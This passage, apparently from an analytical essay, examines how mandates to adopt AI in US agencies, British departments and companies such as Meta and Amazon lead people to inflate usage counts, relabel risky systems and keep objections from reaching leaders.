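Stricter rules apply to *high-impact* uses, in which the AI's output is a "principal basis" for a decision that significantly affects people's rights or safety. Agencies must test these systems before deployment, assess their likely effects and monitor them. Hunton's *OMB issues revised policies on AI use and procurement by federal agencies* adds that agencies must ensure human oversight and offer affected people remedies or appeals. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the safeguards in place and must stop using any high-impact system that lacks them.

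There are two exceptions. Small, temporary pilots are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them. The officer can also waive a safeguard by finding in writing that it would increase overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". Under OMB's rules, the officer must report each waiver within 30 days and recertify it every year, and the agency must publish a summary of the reasons.

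The chief AI officer therefore has to promote AI, keep the inventory, oversee the safeguards and decide on waivers. The memorandum requires an independent review of each high-impact use, which should help, but an officer whose main achievement is a growing list of AI projects still has a reason to be lenient with them.

### What counts as a use

The 2025 inventory lists 3,611 uses. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports 105 percent growth, from 1,757 in 2024. But PYMNTS's *Washington Is Putting AI to Work Across Federal Agencies* gives a 2024 total of 2,133, which makes the growth 69 percent.

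Even the lower figure partly reflects a change in reporting. NASA listed 18 uses in 2024 and 425 in 2025, but its spokeswoman told FedScoop, a news site about government technology, that the agency's actual use had not changed much. NASA had begun to include research projects it previously left out, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Without NASA, the total rises from 2,115 to 3,186, or by 51 percent.

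The total also mixes projects at different stages. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) defines a use case as a specific scenario in which AI is "designed, developed, procured, or used" for an agency's work. Agencies must list projects in development, pilots, systems in operation and systems they retired in the past year. Of the 3,611 entries, only 1,818 were deployed or piloted, and about 9 percent were retired.

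The most common uses of AI barely affect the total. An agency can report 20 everyday applications, including drafting documents, summarising reports and writing code, by certifying once that they exist. A chatbot that 10,000 employees use every morning may therefore add nothing to the count, even though an unfinished prototype adds one.

The inventory's stage column distinguishes prototypes from working systems, but the inventory doesn't show how well the working systems perform. It has a field for the expected benefits of each use but none for the number of users or the measured results. Officials' speeches also leave out this information. Eric Ueland, an OMB official, said that more than three-quarters of large agencies had deployed a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees, which measures access rather than use or results.

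### What the auditors found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, has repeatedly found errors in the inventories. In December 2023 GAO reported that 15 of 20 agencies had submitted incomplete or inaccurate data. Two had listed systems that they later decided were not AI.

The most detailed recent audit, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), covers the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the tax agency. The agency's internal inventory of AI uses grew from 10 in August 2022 to 126 in June 2025. Most of the growth was probably real, since the agency began 84 of the 126 uses in the last three years of that period. But 43 older projects entered the inventory late, which made growth look faster than it was.

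The agency listed 61 percent of the 126 uses as still in development. For more than a quarter, it gave no information about how they would benefit the agency. The inventory also left out several AI tools that officials said contractors provided to help build criminal cases. One system, designed to identify employees who might be a threat to the agency, took more than two and a half years to appear in the inventory.

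These errors mostly differ from those of Soviet factories, which reported goods that did not exist. American agencies more often leave existing systems out of their reports. Their incentives probably explain much of this, since a longer inventory earns no bonus and each new entry means more forms and questions. An agency that wants to impress the White House could still list weak projects, and GAO's finding about missing benefits suggests that it would have little trouble doing so.

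Some adoption starts outside government. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) found that companies sometimes brought AI products to agencies that had no specific requirement for them. Such a product may be useful, but the agency did not start with a defined problem that an auditor could later use to measure the product's success.

### Avoiding the high-impact label

The inventories give agencies more reason to understate risk than to overstate use. An agency that labels a system high-impact must complete the safeguards or switch it off. An agency avoids both if it decides that the system is not a "principal basis" for decisions.

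Suppose an AI system recommends which benefit claims to refuse, and an employee makes the final decision. If employees follow the recommendation 95 times out of 100, the system has a large influence on the result, but the agency could still argue that the employee's judgement was the principal basis for the decision. The Biden administration's rules covered systems that "significantly influence" outcomes, so it would have been harder for the agency to argue that the rules didn't apply.

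Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) compared the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of the risky uses that could be matched by name, 175 kept an equivalent label and 32 lost it, including nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. Another eight uses gained the label. Agencies cited the "principal basis" test in more than half of all downgrades. A change in the definition should change some labels even if everyone applies it honestly.

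Other evidence suggests that some agencies avoided the rules more deliberately. Agencies put 110 uses in a category for systems that the rules presume are high-impact but that the agency has decided are not. Around the April deadline, several agencies edited their inventories, and some removed the high-impact label. FedScoop asked 28 agencies how they had met the deadline and found that some had complied, some had reclassified uses and a few appeared to have missed it.

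Agencies also differ greatly in how they apply the "high-impact" label. The Department of Health and Human Services has the longest list of active uses, 447 according to GovExec (2026), but labels very few of them high-impact. Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* (2026) criticises inconsistent labelling and notes that most public descriptions are a single sentence. In August 2026 the government's personnel office said that AI used to support the evaluation of job applicants is probably not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026).

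Where agencies do accept the label, their records are often incomplete. Brookings found that more than 85 percent of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information about safeguards. This does not prove that those uses were unsafe, because an agency may have tested a system and left the box blank, but readers of the inventory cannot tell whether it did.

Staff cuts make the safeguards harder to carry out. In October 2026 an IT official at the Agriculture Department called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). If other agencies are in the same position, some may record a human check that has become a formality. The official's frankness is a good sign, because it let outsiders learn of the problem without an audit.

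### The Pentagon's exemption

The Defense Department has given the bluntest order, to log in to GenAI.mil and learn it. The department publishes the platform's user count but does not have to submit an AI inventory, so GAO left it out of a review of agencies' inventories.

The Pentagon must still report when it waives the safeguards, except for national security systems. Outsiders know roughly how many people have used the platform, but they have no inventory showing what the department uses AI for. The order to log in also has no published penalty for units that ignore it. A commander who wanted to look compliant could have everyone open the platform once, and they would all correctly be counted as users.

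### British trials and algorithm records

Britain's main plan is the AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025, which the entrepreneur Matt Clifford wrote for the government. It has 50 recommendations, and ministers agreed to take all of them forward. For public services, it proposed a "scan, pilot, scale" approach, in which departments look for promising tools, test them and spread the ones that work. Like M-25-21, the plan set no usage quota for individual officials.

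Two trials of Microsoft's Copilot assistant in late 2024 show how much the choice of measure matters. In one, the Government Digital Service gave Copilot to 20,000 civil servants for three months, and they estimated that it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day. Over 220 working days, that would be about 95 hours each. The figure relies on the civil servants' own estimates, and the programmers' estimates in METR's trial were badly wrong. It also does not show what the civil servants did with the time.

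The Department for Business and Trade ran a smaller trial with 1,000 licences. It asked users about the assistant and also observed people doing set tasks with and without it. With the assistant, people summarised reports faster and better. They made slides faster but less well, and analysed spreadsheets more slowly and less accurately. Only a few people took part in the observed tasks, so the results for each task are uncertain. The department found no robust evidence that the time saved had made staff more productive. It had no usage target to meet, and it published this disappointing result about its own pilot.

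Britain has done less well at recording its algorithms. In February 2024 the government made its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard mandatory for central departments, which must publish a record of any algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or deals with the public directly. By January 2025 there were only 33 records, and Parliament's Public Accounts Committee criticised the low number in March. The requirement is government policy, not law, and a department that publishes nothing faces no fine.

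### Who catches a false report

The four systems differ most in what happens to an organisation that falls short.

| System | What leaders order | What they count | Who checks | If an organisation falls short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English hospitals, early 2000s | Shorter waits, with deadlines | Waiting and response times | Auditors and inspectors, irregularly | Low rating; managers may lose their jobs |
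| US civilian agencies | Faster AI adoption, with safeguards | AI uses by stage and risk | OMB, GAO, inspectors general | Must stop unsafe high-impact uses; otherwise mostly criticism |
| Pentagon | Log in and learn AI | Platform users | No public AI inventory | No published penalty |
| British departments | Test AI and spread what works | Time saved; algorithm records | Parliament and its auditors | Criticism |

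Hospitals faced the harshest penalties and provide the clearest case of invented figures. The comparison is rough because investigators have also examined hospitals for longer, but it fits the Soviet and Chinese evidence that people falsify more when missing a target can end a career. American managers have also falsified figures under similar pressure. At a veterans' hospital in Phoenix, some kept an off-the-books waiting list because they thought it was the only way to hit their target.

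Auditors in a democracy can publish their findings, but they can miss problems they don't check for. Bevan and Hood describe an "audit hole" in the English system, in which nobody systematically checked the data behind the ratings. Auditors who spot-checked 41 hospital trusts found reporting errors at 19 and deliberate misreporting at three. Another inquiry found that nine trusts had improperly adjusted their waiting lists. Four had identified the problem themselves, and the other five cases came to light only after pressure from outsiders.

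Ministers had little reason to close the gap, because they also got credit for the hospitals' good results. OMB is in a similar position, because it collects the inventories and also runs the adoption campaign, which longer inventories make look successful.

Legislatures and the press can apply pressure when the executive does not, though slowly. The Small Business Administration, which supports small companies, published no inventory of its AI uses from 2021 to 2024, according to MeriTalk's *SBA falls short on mandated AI disclosure, GAO warns*. In 2024 it kept an internal list but did not publish it, and a senator asked why it had not reported uses that its own officials had mentioned in public, according to ExecutiveGov. It published seven uses in March 2026. Six months later, its inspector general was still asking for an AI governance board and better classification of high-impact uses,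 according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). The agency received letters and recommendations over five years of missed or late reports, and the public learned about the lapses.

Officials who cannot easily be dismissed should be freer to report that a project has failed, but it is hard to say how much freer. Many of the government's AI specialists had little job protection in 2025 because they were recent hires still on probation, and Brookings could not determine how many had lost their jobs. Comparing reports by protected and unprotected staff on similar projects would test whether protection makes a difference.

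The largest gap in the evidence is whether the AI systems are used and whether they help. Auditors have shown that inventories omit systems and leave fields blank, but they have not estimated how many of the listed systems are unused. GAO could investigate both questions by randomly sampling deployed uses, reading the usage logs and comparing the work before and after each system was introduced.

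## How usage counts are inflated in companies

Companies can measure AI use more easily than the auditors of government AI can, because their software records how much each employee uses it. Researchers have studied some of these logs, and journalists have reported on others. In early 2026, staff at several technology companies began competing to use the most tokens, a practice known as *tokenmaxxing*.

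### Leaderboards at Meta and Amazon

At Meta, an employee independently built a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics", after Anthropic's Claude models. Munis (2026), in *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete*, reports that the leaderboard tracked more than 85,000 employees, ranked the top 250 and awarded titles such as "Token Legend". In one 30-day period, employees used more than 60 trillion tokens, an average of about 700 million each. The top user used 281 billion, about 400 times the average. At $5 per million tokens, the price Munis uses, that could have cost Meta $1.4 million. Some employees left AI agents running for hours to increase their totals.

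Munis reports no formal link between the leaderboard and performance reviews. But Meta had told staff that "AI-driven impact" would be a core expectation in 2026, and in January it changed its reviews so that top performers could earn bonuses of 200 percent or more. Employees had reason to think a high rank might help them.

The board's creator took it down two days after the press reported on it, explaining in a message that people had shared its data outside the company. Meta said it had not asked for the removal, and it kept a separate official dashboard of token use for software engineers. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, had said that his best engineer spent the equivalent of a salary on tokens and was "5x to 10x more productive". He later sent staff a memo saying that token use alone does not measure impact, according to Quartz.

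Amazon had an official target for more than 80 percent of its developers to use AI each week. The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards* relays a *Financial Times* report that some staff ran unnecessary tasks on MeshClaw, an in-house tool for creating AI agents, to raise their token counts. Officially, these counts did not affect performance reviews, but one employee told the *Financial Times* that managers looked at them anyway. Roytburg (2026) notes in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* that several other employees feared the same.

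The best-known Amazon leaderboard, KiroRank, scored activity on Kiro, the company's AI platform for developers. A group of employees built it to show colleagues how AI could speed up their work. Amazon said KiroRank was "not a formal or approved tool" in a statement quoted in HCAMag's *Amazon shuts down AI leaderboard after 'tokenmaxxing'*. According to Lichtenberg's *‘We may be flying blind’* (2026), Amazon shut it down on 29 May, 17 days after the first reports of padding.

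Amazon's official announcement said that it closed the board because it had achieved its goal of encouraging AI use, according to 404 Media, but employees suspected that the reason was that the board was expensive and easy to cheat. Some admitted cheating, including one who cheated after managers complained about their low AI use. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, largely confirmed the employees' suspicion when he told staff that padding their usage had raised costs and asked them not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI".

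These boards apparently carried no official reward or penalty, but people still inflated their scores. Some did it just for rank and because they suspected managers were watching. Nobody has published the share of tokens used on needless tasks at either company, so it is impossible to tell from the totals how common this was.

Leaderboards inflate use differently from quotas. An employee with a quota of 200 queries has no reason to send a 201st, but on a leaderboard more tokens always mean a higher score. Agents make the extra tokens almost effortless to generate. If a filler query takes a minute to write, 100 of them take an hour and 40 minutes. An employee could instead spend one minute telling several agents to keep rewriting a large program overnight, and they might use a billion tokens by morning. At $5 per million tokens, that would cost the company $5,000. Soviet managers stopped padding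 when hiding the gap became too much trouble, but Amazon bore nearly all the cost of its employees' padding, so they had little reason to stop until somebody checked the bill.

### Budgets and caps

Some companies limited AI use because of its cost. Uber spent its annual budget for AI agents in three months and then capped each developer's spending at $1,500 a month, according to Quartz. Constantin (2026) reports in *Tokenminimizing* that Meta and AT&T were also capping staff use by June. In August, Uber's technology chief said that the "so-called tokenmaxxing era" was ending, according to Rogelberg (2026) in *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months*.

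High spending doesn't prove that the work was pointless, and Uber's developers may have spent most of the budget on real tasks. Huang, Brookhart and Patel (2026) interviewed more than 50 corporate customers for *TokenBudgeting*. They concluded that the Meta and Uber stories were overstated and reflected poor incentives that they did not find elsewhere. The interviews are useful evidence that extreme spending was unusual, but weaker evidence about padding, because a manager who has never read the logs may not know about it.

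Some leaders also had a reason not to look closely at usage counts. Roytburg points out that Amazon, Microsoft and Meta have invested heavily in the AI they encourage employees to use. High internal use makes those investments look better, much as a factory's fulfilled plan did for the regional Party secretary. But Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, doubted that these companies' own staff accounted for a disproportionate share of AI sales.

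### The 200-query rule

The logs of the Chinese device maker that required 200 queries a month show padding in much more detail. *The Double-Edged Sword of Mandatory AI Adoption* (Gong, Li and Pu, 2026) describes how the rule worked. The company specialises in heart and blood-vessel devices and built its assistant on DeepSeek's models. Most employees ignored the assistant, even though it could prepare a market research report in a few minutes, about 90 percent faster than an employee working by hand, and emails it helped to write raised customers' response rate from 30 to 55 percent.

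The chief executive's office issued the order on 31 March 2025 and asked for "effective" queries. Anyone who sent fewer than 180 a month received a warning the first time and a fine of 200 yuan (about $28) for repeated failure.

Employees clustered at exactly 200 queries, though 180 would have been enough to avoid the penalty. Some may have wanted a margin in case headquarters rejected a few queries as ineffective, while others may have aimed for the number in the notice. A modest fine and an official number were enough to produce clustering like that in Soviet reports, where much larger sums were at stake.

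For their fuller study in September, Gong and colleagues separated queries that were repeated or unrelated to the employee's job from those that were new and work-related. This method can wrongly count a salesperson's question as filler when they repeat it because the first answer was poor, and can wrongly count a new question about heart valves as real work when they ignore the answer. The second error seems more likely under a quota, since asking a new question takes little more effort than repeating one and looks better if anyone checks. The true share of filler may therefore have been higher than the 31 percent the researchers found.

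Gong and colleagues also found in the January case study that salespeople who sent more queries overall tended to sell less, but those who sent more work-related queries tended to sell more. They conclude that filler queries took time away from customers and that the assistant was valuable when employees used it properly.

Those correlations could also appear if the assistant had no effect on sales. Suppose a busy salesperson with many customers sends 90 work-related queries and 90 filler ones, just enough to avoid a warning. A colleague with few customers sends 40 work-related queries and, with time to spare, 170 filler ones. Having more customers leads the busy salesperson to sell more, send more work-related queries and send fewer queries in total, which produces both correlations.

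The later study has a better comparison because branches lowered the target from 200 to 100 at different times. Researchers could compare employees whose target had just fallen with those whose target had not. Since the timing did not depend on a salesperson's own customers, the 7 percent rise in sales after the change is much stronger evidence that filler was costing the company money.

It provides little evidence that useful queries increase sales, because the number of useful queries barely changed. The claim that proper use of the assistant helps salespeople still depends on the January correlation.

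The sales increase is also larger than the time saved would suggest. If a salesperson sends 60 fewer queries a month and each takes two minutes, this saves two hours, or slightly more than 1 percent of a working month. Sales rose by several times that percentage. One possible explanation is that salespeople rushed to finish the quota at the end of the month, when they may also have been trying to close orders. The estimate of the sales increase could also be too high.

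### An order to double output

Other companies set targets for finished work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to double their output within a year by using AI. The company measured output by the number of *pull requests* each engineer merged per month. A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code, which colleagues can check before it is merged into the main version. The study covered 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

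The company roughly met the target. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. But output rose by only about 10 percent around the date of the order, and by about another 12 percent when each developer started using AI. The rest of the increase built up over months of use.

He and colleagues tested whether developers had simply found ways to raise the count:

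- **Timing.** If people were padding under pressure, the count should have jumped soon after the order, including among people who didn't use AI. Instead it rose after each developer adopted the tools, and took about nine months to double.
- **Size.** Developers can raise the count by splitting one change into several. However, the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61.
- **Type of work.** New features per developer rose 2.1 times and bug fixes 2.6 times, both faster than the overall count.
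- **Working time.** Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain.

These results fit slow learning much better than compliance for show. One reason may be that the target applied to the whole organisation, so no one had a personal threshold to reach. Another is that a reviewer has to approve a change before it is merged, while a chatbot query counts as soon as the employee sends it.

That second safeguard, human review, weakened as output rose. The number of pull requests grew faster than the number of reviewers, so each reviewer had to handle about twice as many. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written comment from a human fell from about 39 to 21 percent. The share that received an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 percent, and these reviews partly replaced the human ones.

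The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But developers reverse a change only after somebody notices a problem, so faults that appear after a year, or code that becomes harder to maintain, would not show up in this measure. The company's official target would not have shown the decline in human review either, because a merged pull request counted the same whether or not anyone had read it.

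The gains were also expensive. Monthly spending on Claude Code, the company's main AI coding tool, rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold.

Developers chose when to adopt AI and how heavily to use it, so the size of its effect is uncertain. He and colleagues prefer an estimate that output rose to 1.46 times its earlier level, after allowing for changes that affected everyone. Two other methods gave increases of only about 14 and 18 percent, neither clearly significant, although the researchers argue that these methods understate gains that grow with use. The setting was also unusually favourable. The company put no limit on tokens, and the gain was 44 percent in newer parts of its code but a statistically insignificant 12 percent in older parts.

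### More changes, few more releases

The doubling is mostly consistent with the study by Demirer and colleagues when the two studies are compared at the same stage of work. They may seem to conflict because Demirer and colleagues found that coding activity rose by as much as 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent.

| | He and colleagues | Demirer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 802 at one company | More than 100,000 on GitHub |
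| Order to use AI | Yes, with a target of double output | None studied |
| Comparison | Each developer before and after adopting AI | A similarly active developer a year earlier |
| Pull requests | 2.1 times as many | 2.5 times as many |
| Releases | Not measured | 1.3 times as many |
| Evidence of value | No rise in reversals | No rise in total use of new apps |

Both studies found that pull requests at least doubled. Demirer and colleagues also tracked the work through to release and found that most of the increase had disappeared by then. The increase shrank similarly with older tools. Autocomplete, which suggests code as a developer types, raised lines of code by 228 percent, commits by 36 percent and releases by 10 percent.

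Human review was the bottleneck at the software company, which kept work moving by letting software do more of the checking. Teams would probably have merged fewer changes if they had insisted on human review, and even if they had merged everything, they would still have had to decide what to release.

Releases are also an imperfect measure. If pull requests rise to 2.5 times their previous number and releases to 1.3 times, each release contains nearly twice as many pull requests on average, so customers could be getting larger updates. The app marketplaces give some reason to doubt this, because a larger share of new apps failed to attract even a modest audience. But the marketplaces do not cover the business software sold by the company that He and colleagues studied, so its customers may have benefited more than app users did. Counting the features that customers adopt would help settle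 the question.

### Staged efficiency cases

Some Chinese companies have tried to solve the problem by asking for evidence of results. According to China.com's *打工人开始“表演”AI提效了吗* (2026), employers that had rewarded heavy AI use in early 2026 began in June to worry about returns. They told staff to include "efficiency cases" in their weekly reports, with figures showing what AI had improved.

Staff also learned to stage efficiency cases. An employee at an e-commerce company in Hangzhou, whom the article calls Li Zhao, first met the demand for AI use by having AI run "competitor monitoring" while Li watched short videos. When the department asked for an efficiency case, Li used AI to transcribe a half-hour recording of the boss's meeting and described this as building a process for structuring voice information. The department named it an outstanding case.

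A product manager at a Beijing internet company, whom the article calls Li Mo, used AI to write code and design screens that nobody could use, and scored well for a positive attitude. When the rules became stricter, Li Mo packaged routine tasks such as market research as custom AI "skills" (reusable instructions), which looked efficient but saved no time.

The transcript shows how employees can exaggerate the time saved in these cases without lying. AI saves *n*(*t*₀ − *t*₁), where *n* is the number of times someone would have done the task anyway, *t*₀ is the time it takes by hand and *t*₁ is the time with AI. If typing up the recording takes two hours by hand and five minutes with AI, an employee can truthfully report saving 115 minutes, or 96 percent. But if nobody would have typed it up by hand, *n* is zero and AI saved no time.

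A manager can check a query count automatically, but checking an efficiency case requires knowing how often the task came up before and how long it took. Employees also choose which case to submit, so if 100 people each report their best result of the month, the average report will look much better than the average use of AI.

The article is weak evidence of how common staged cases are, because it reposts anecdotes from a blog and gives no figures. It also acknowledges that AI saved time on sorting customer complaints and writing meeting minutes. Still, its account agrees with the earlier reports of Chinese employers who had staff invent AI achievements. Amazon has replaced token counts with "normalised deployments", which HCAMag describes as engineers regularly using AI to write useful code. This measure could run into a similar difficulty, because somebody has to decide which code is useful.

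### The comparison with the Great Leap Forward

In April 2026 the blogger Hanchung Lee published *The AI Great Leap Forward*, which the digest Fred Talks (2026) reprinted. Lee compares companies' orders to adopt AI to Mao's Great Leap Forward, in which officials reported impossible harvests and villagers made useless steel in backyard furnaces. The essay is a polemic with few sources, but some of its comparisons are helpful.

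The strongest parallel with the grain reports is competitive reporting. Lee describes a meeting in which one team says AI cut development time by 40 percent, the next says 60 percent, and a third says it automated 80 percent of analysts' work, though the same number of people still do that work. Nobody asks how the teams measured these gains, and the board invests more. As with the grain reports, a large claim is as easy to make as a small one. Research on Chinese cities also found that leaders exaggerated more when their rivals were doing well.

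The comparison with false grain reports fits token counts less well. An official could report grain that did not exist, but Amazon employees who padded their scores used real tokens that the company had to pay for. The token counts were accurate, and the cost led managers to act within weeks. An exaggerated efficiency claim adds no such cost, so it could go uncorrected for much longer.

Lee's comparison with backyard steel is only partly right. The essay describes teams with no training in AI that build polished tools, never test the output and do not notice when it is wrong. That seems possible, but AI is not useless in the way the steel was. Most queries at the device maker concerned real work even under the quota, and the software company's developers produced more and larger changes.

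Two of Lee's other comparisons are closer to predictions. Mao's campaign to kill sparrows led to a plague of locusts, and Lee expects companies that cut middle managers and software testers to find out later that they needed those employees. The concern is reasonable because human code review has declined, but the number of reversed changes does not yet show a problem. Lee also argues that employees who have to turn their expertise into instructions for AI agents will leave out crucial details to protect their jobs. The essay links to a tool apparently made for this purpose, but one tool is not evidence that the practice is common.

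The comparison fails most clearly on consequences. China's false harvest reports contributed to a famine, whereas false efficiency claims that lead a board to invest too much lose shareholders' money. A closer equivalent would be a company that believed a false report that AI had automated 80 percent of a department's work, dismissed most of the staff, and left the rest to do what AI could not. HCAMag notes that Amazon has been cutting jobs while expanding AI, but there is no evidence that inflated figures caused the cuts.

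Companies can also reverse a mistake more easily than a one-party state can. Lee's own example is Klarna, a payments company that announced in 2024 it would replace the software supplier Salesforce with tools it had built using AI. According to the essay, Klarna ended up buying from another supplier.

### The case for a push

Luria called Amazon's reported tokenmaxxing unhealthy but also gave the main argument for some kind of incentive. "Humans are rigid in how they do things," he told Roytburg, and most will not try something new without a reason.

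The device maker's experience supports Luria's argument, because hardly anyone there used a tool designed for their work until the order. The software company's experience adds another reason for a push, since a developer who gave up after a month would have seen only a small part of the eventual gain. He and colleagues treat the order there as a catalyst because it set off the main wave of adoption, but about a fifth of the developers in their main analysis never started using the tools.

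This supports getting people to start using AI more than it supports permanent high quotas. At the device maker, employees who kept the target of 200 sent no more useful queries than those whose target had fallen to 100. He and colleagues also cite interviews with developers that describe a "productivity pressure paradox", in which an employer that demands higher output without giving people time to learn the tools can undermine the gains it wants. The researchers recommend that companies help staff use AI well before demanding results, and set targets for human review as well as output.

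A low requirement also limits the waste. Amazon's target of weekly use is easy to fake, since one trivial prompt might be enough, so managers learn very little from it about who benefits from AI. But an employee who fakes it wastes a minute a week and has no reason to leave agents running all night.

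## Why objections do not reach the top

Branches of the Chinese device maker complained about the time the 200-query target took, but not about the filler queries that employees knew they were sending to meet it.

### Three reasons to keep quiet

Morrison and Milliken (2000), in *Organizational silence*, use the title phrase to mean employees' widespread withholding of information about potential problems. They attribute this silence more to the organisation than to timid individuals. Managers who dislike criticism and assume that staff complain out of self-interest tend to run workplaces with no channel for complaints.

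Employees usually give two reasons for their silence. According to *Sounds of Silence*, they expect speaking up to bring trouble, and they expect it to make no difference. The article cites an *Industry Week* survey of 845 line managers, in which only 29 percent of first-level supervisors thought their organisation encouraged people to express opinions openly. In a 2003 interview study of 40 full-time employees, summarised in the Institute for Public Relations' *Employee Silence and Upward Communication*, 85 percent had kept quiet about a problem at least once. The belief that speaking up would be futile was the third most common reason they gave, according to NYU Stern's *Professor Frances Milliken and Professor Elizabeth Morrison's joint research on employee silence*.

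A third reason, which people are less likely to admit, is that they gain from good news. A Soviet regional secretary shared the credit for fulfilled plans, and a manager whose team is credited with a successful AI rollout may share a bonus. In 1962 the management researcher William Read found that managers who most wanted promotion told their superiors least accurately about problems at work, especially if they did not trust those superiors.

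Suppose an employee thinks a complaint has a chance *p* of fixing a bad tool, and a fix is worth *b*. The chance of punishment is *q*, its cost is *c*, and the employee would lose a share *s* of the reported success. The employee speaks up if

*pb* > *qc* + *s*.

With *p* = 0.3, *b* = 100, *q* = 0.1, *c* = 200 and *s* = 5, the expected benefit of speaking (*pb* = 30) exceeds the expected loss (*qc* + *s* = 25), so the employee complains. If the chance of a fix, *p*, falls to 0.2, the employee keeps quiet, although punishment is no more likely. If the team's bonus instead raises *s* to 40, the employee keeps quiet even if the employer abolishes punishment. Legal protection for people who complain therefore reduces only the risk of punishment, which is one of the three causes of silence.

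People show some reluctance to pass on bad news even when their jobs are not at risk. In 1970 the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser had people learn of an urgent message from home for a stranger. People tended to tell the stranger when the news was good, but often mentioned only that there was a message when it was bad. Rosen and Tesser called this the "mum effect". In a later experiment by Charles Bond and Evan Anderson, people hesitated to tell a test-taker about a failed test if the test-taker could see them, but not if they were hidden from view. This suggests that anonymity would help people overcome awkwardness as well as fear.

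### When everyone agrees in public

People who stay silent also mislead one another. The economist Timur Kuran used the term *preference falsification* for expressing, under social pressure, a view one does not hold. Each person who does this makes the official view look more popular, which adds to the pressure on everyone else.

Suppose ten people in a department all dislike an AI tool they have to use. One will object alone. Two others will each object once two colleagues have, and the other seven need between three and nine colleagues to object first, with a different number for each person. Only the first person objects, so the manager concludes that the other nine are content. Then one of the two who were waiting for two colleagues has a bad week with the tool and decides that one is enough. This slight change in one person's willingness to speak produces a second objector, which prompts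 a third, then a fourth, until all ten have objected.

Kuran used this mechanism to explain why the East European revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone, including many who took part. It predicts that support for an unpopular order can look solid until shortly before it collapses. It doesn't predict when, because nobody can observe how many colleagues would have to object before each person joined them. That also makes the theory hard to test, since a workplace that stays quiet for years might be full of hidden critics or might be satisfied. Comparing anonymous answers with signed ones would give some idea of which is true.

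### How filtering compounds

Even employees who speak up usually speak to a supervisor, not to the chief executive. If a warning has to pass through five levels of management and each passes it on with probability 0.7, the chance that it arrives is 0.7⁵, or about 17 percent, although no single manager is especially secretive.

Adding a direct channel to the top, such as a hotline, that works half the time raises the chance that the warning arrives to 1 − (0.83 × 0.5), or about 58 percent, because the warning is lost only if both routes fail. Even a mediocre channel that bypasses the hierarchy helps more than a large increase in how often managers pass warnings on. Without the channel, each of the five managers would have to pass on about 90 percent of warnings to get the same result.

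These figures assume that every manager decides independently and that the hotline's failures are unrelated to the managers' silence. But a climate of fear in a company can affect all its managers and the hotline at once. Suppose half of companies are open, with managers who pass on 90 percent of warnings and a hotline that works 90 percent of the time. In the other half, managers pass on 50 percent and the hotline works 10 percent of the time. The averages are still 70 percent for managers and 50 percent for the hotline.

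| | Arrives through managers | Arrives by either route |
|---|---|---|
| Open companies | 59% | 96% |
| Fearful companies | 3% | 13% |
| Average | 31% | 54% |

The average is not much below 58 percent, but a warning in a fearful company still has only about one chance in eight.

A large number of witnesses can similarly make an objection seem more likely to reach the top than it is. If ten people notice a fault and each has an independent 17 percent chance of getting a report through to the top, at least one succeeds 84 percent of the time. But if all ten report to the same supervisor, and that supervisor and each manager above make a single decision about the whole matter, the chance is still 17 percent.

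Filtering is useful because leaders cannot read every complaint and some complaints are wrong. If a warning must pass through five managers, and each passes on 70 percent of sound warnings but only 40 percent of mistaken ones, about 17 percent of the sound warnings and 1 percent of the mistaken ones reach the top. The warnings that arrive are then fairly reliable, though most sound ones are lost. This benefit disappears if managers drop warnings because they are unwelcome rather than because they are wrong.

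### What workers hide about AI

Leaders who order AI use often use it too little themselves to notice when a warning has not reached them. Fortune (2026) describes a survey of more than 6,000 senior executives in four countries, in which nearly 70 percent used AI at work for less than an hour a week and 28 percent never used it.

The most direct evidence that workers hide doubts comes from a survey by Howdy.com, a company that recruits technology workers. Macao News' *A sixth of US workers pretend to use AI* reports that the survey covered 1,047 full-time professionals in the United States. Three-quarters said their employers expected them to use AI. BetaNews' *Some employees feel so pressured to use AI, they're pretending they are* reports that 22 percent felt pressure to use it in ways that made them uneasy, and 16 percent sometimes pretended to use it. But HR Dive reports that most respondents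 agreed with their leaders' approach to AI, so the survey does not show widespread hidden opposition.

Pretending to understand AI is more common, though perhaps declining. WalkMe, which sells software that helps staff use other software, commissioned a survey of 2,037 working American adults. Fortune's *Workers are lying less about AI* (2026) reports that 28.3 percent admitted to pretending to know about AI in a meeting, down from 45.2 percent a year earlier. Some of that fall may be because more people now know about AI.

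Workers also have reasons to hide AI use. For *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring*, Atlassian, another seller of workplace software, had people judge the same email from the same imaginary colleague, with or without a note that AI had helped. People judged less favorably when the note was included. An employee might therefore exaggerate AI use to a manager who counts it and hide it from a colleague who thinks it lazy. Surveys that ask people how much they use AI could overstate or understate the true amount.

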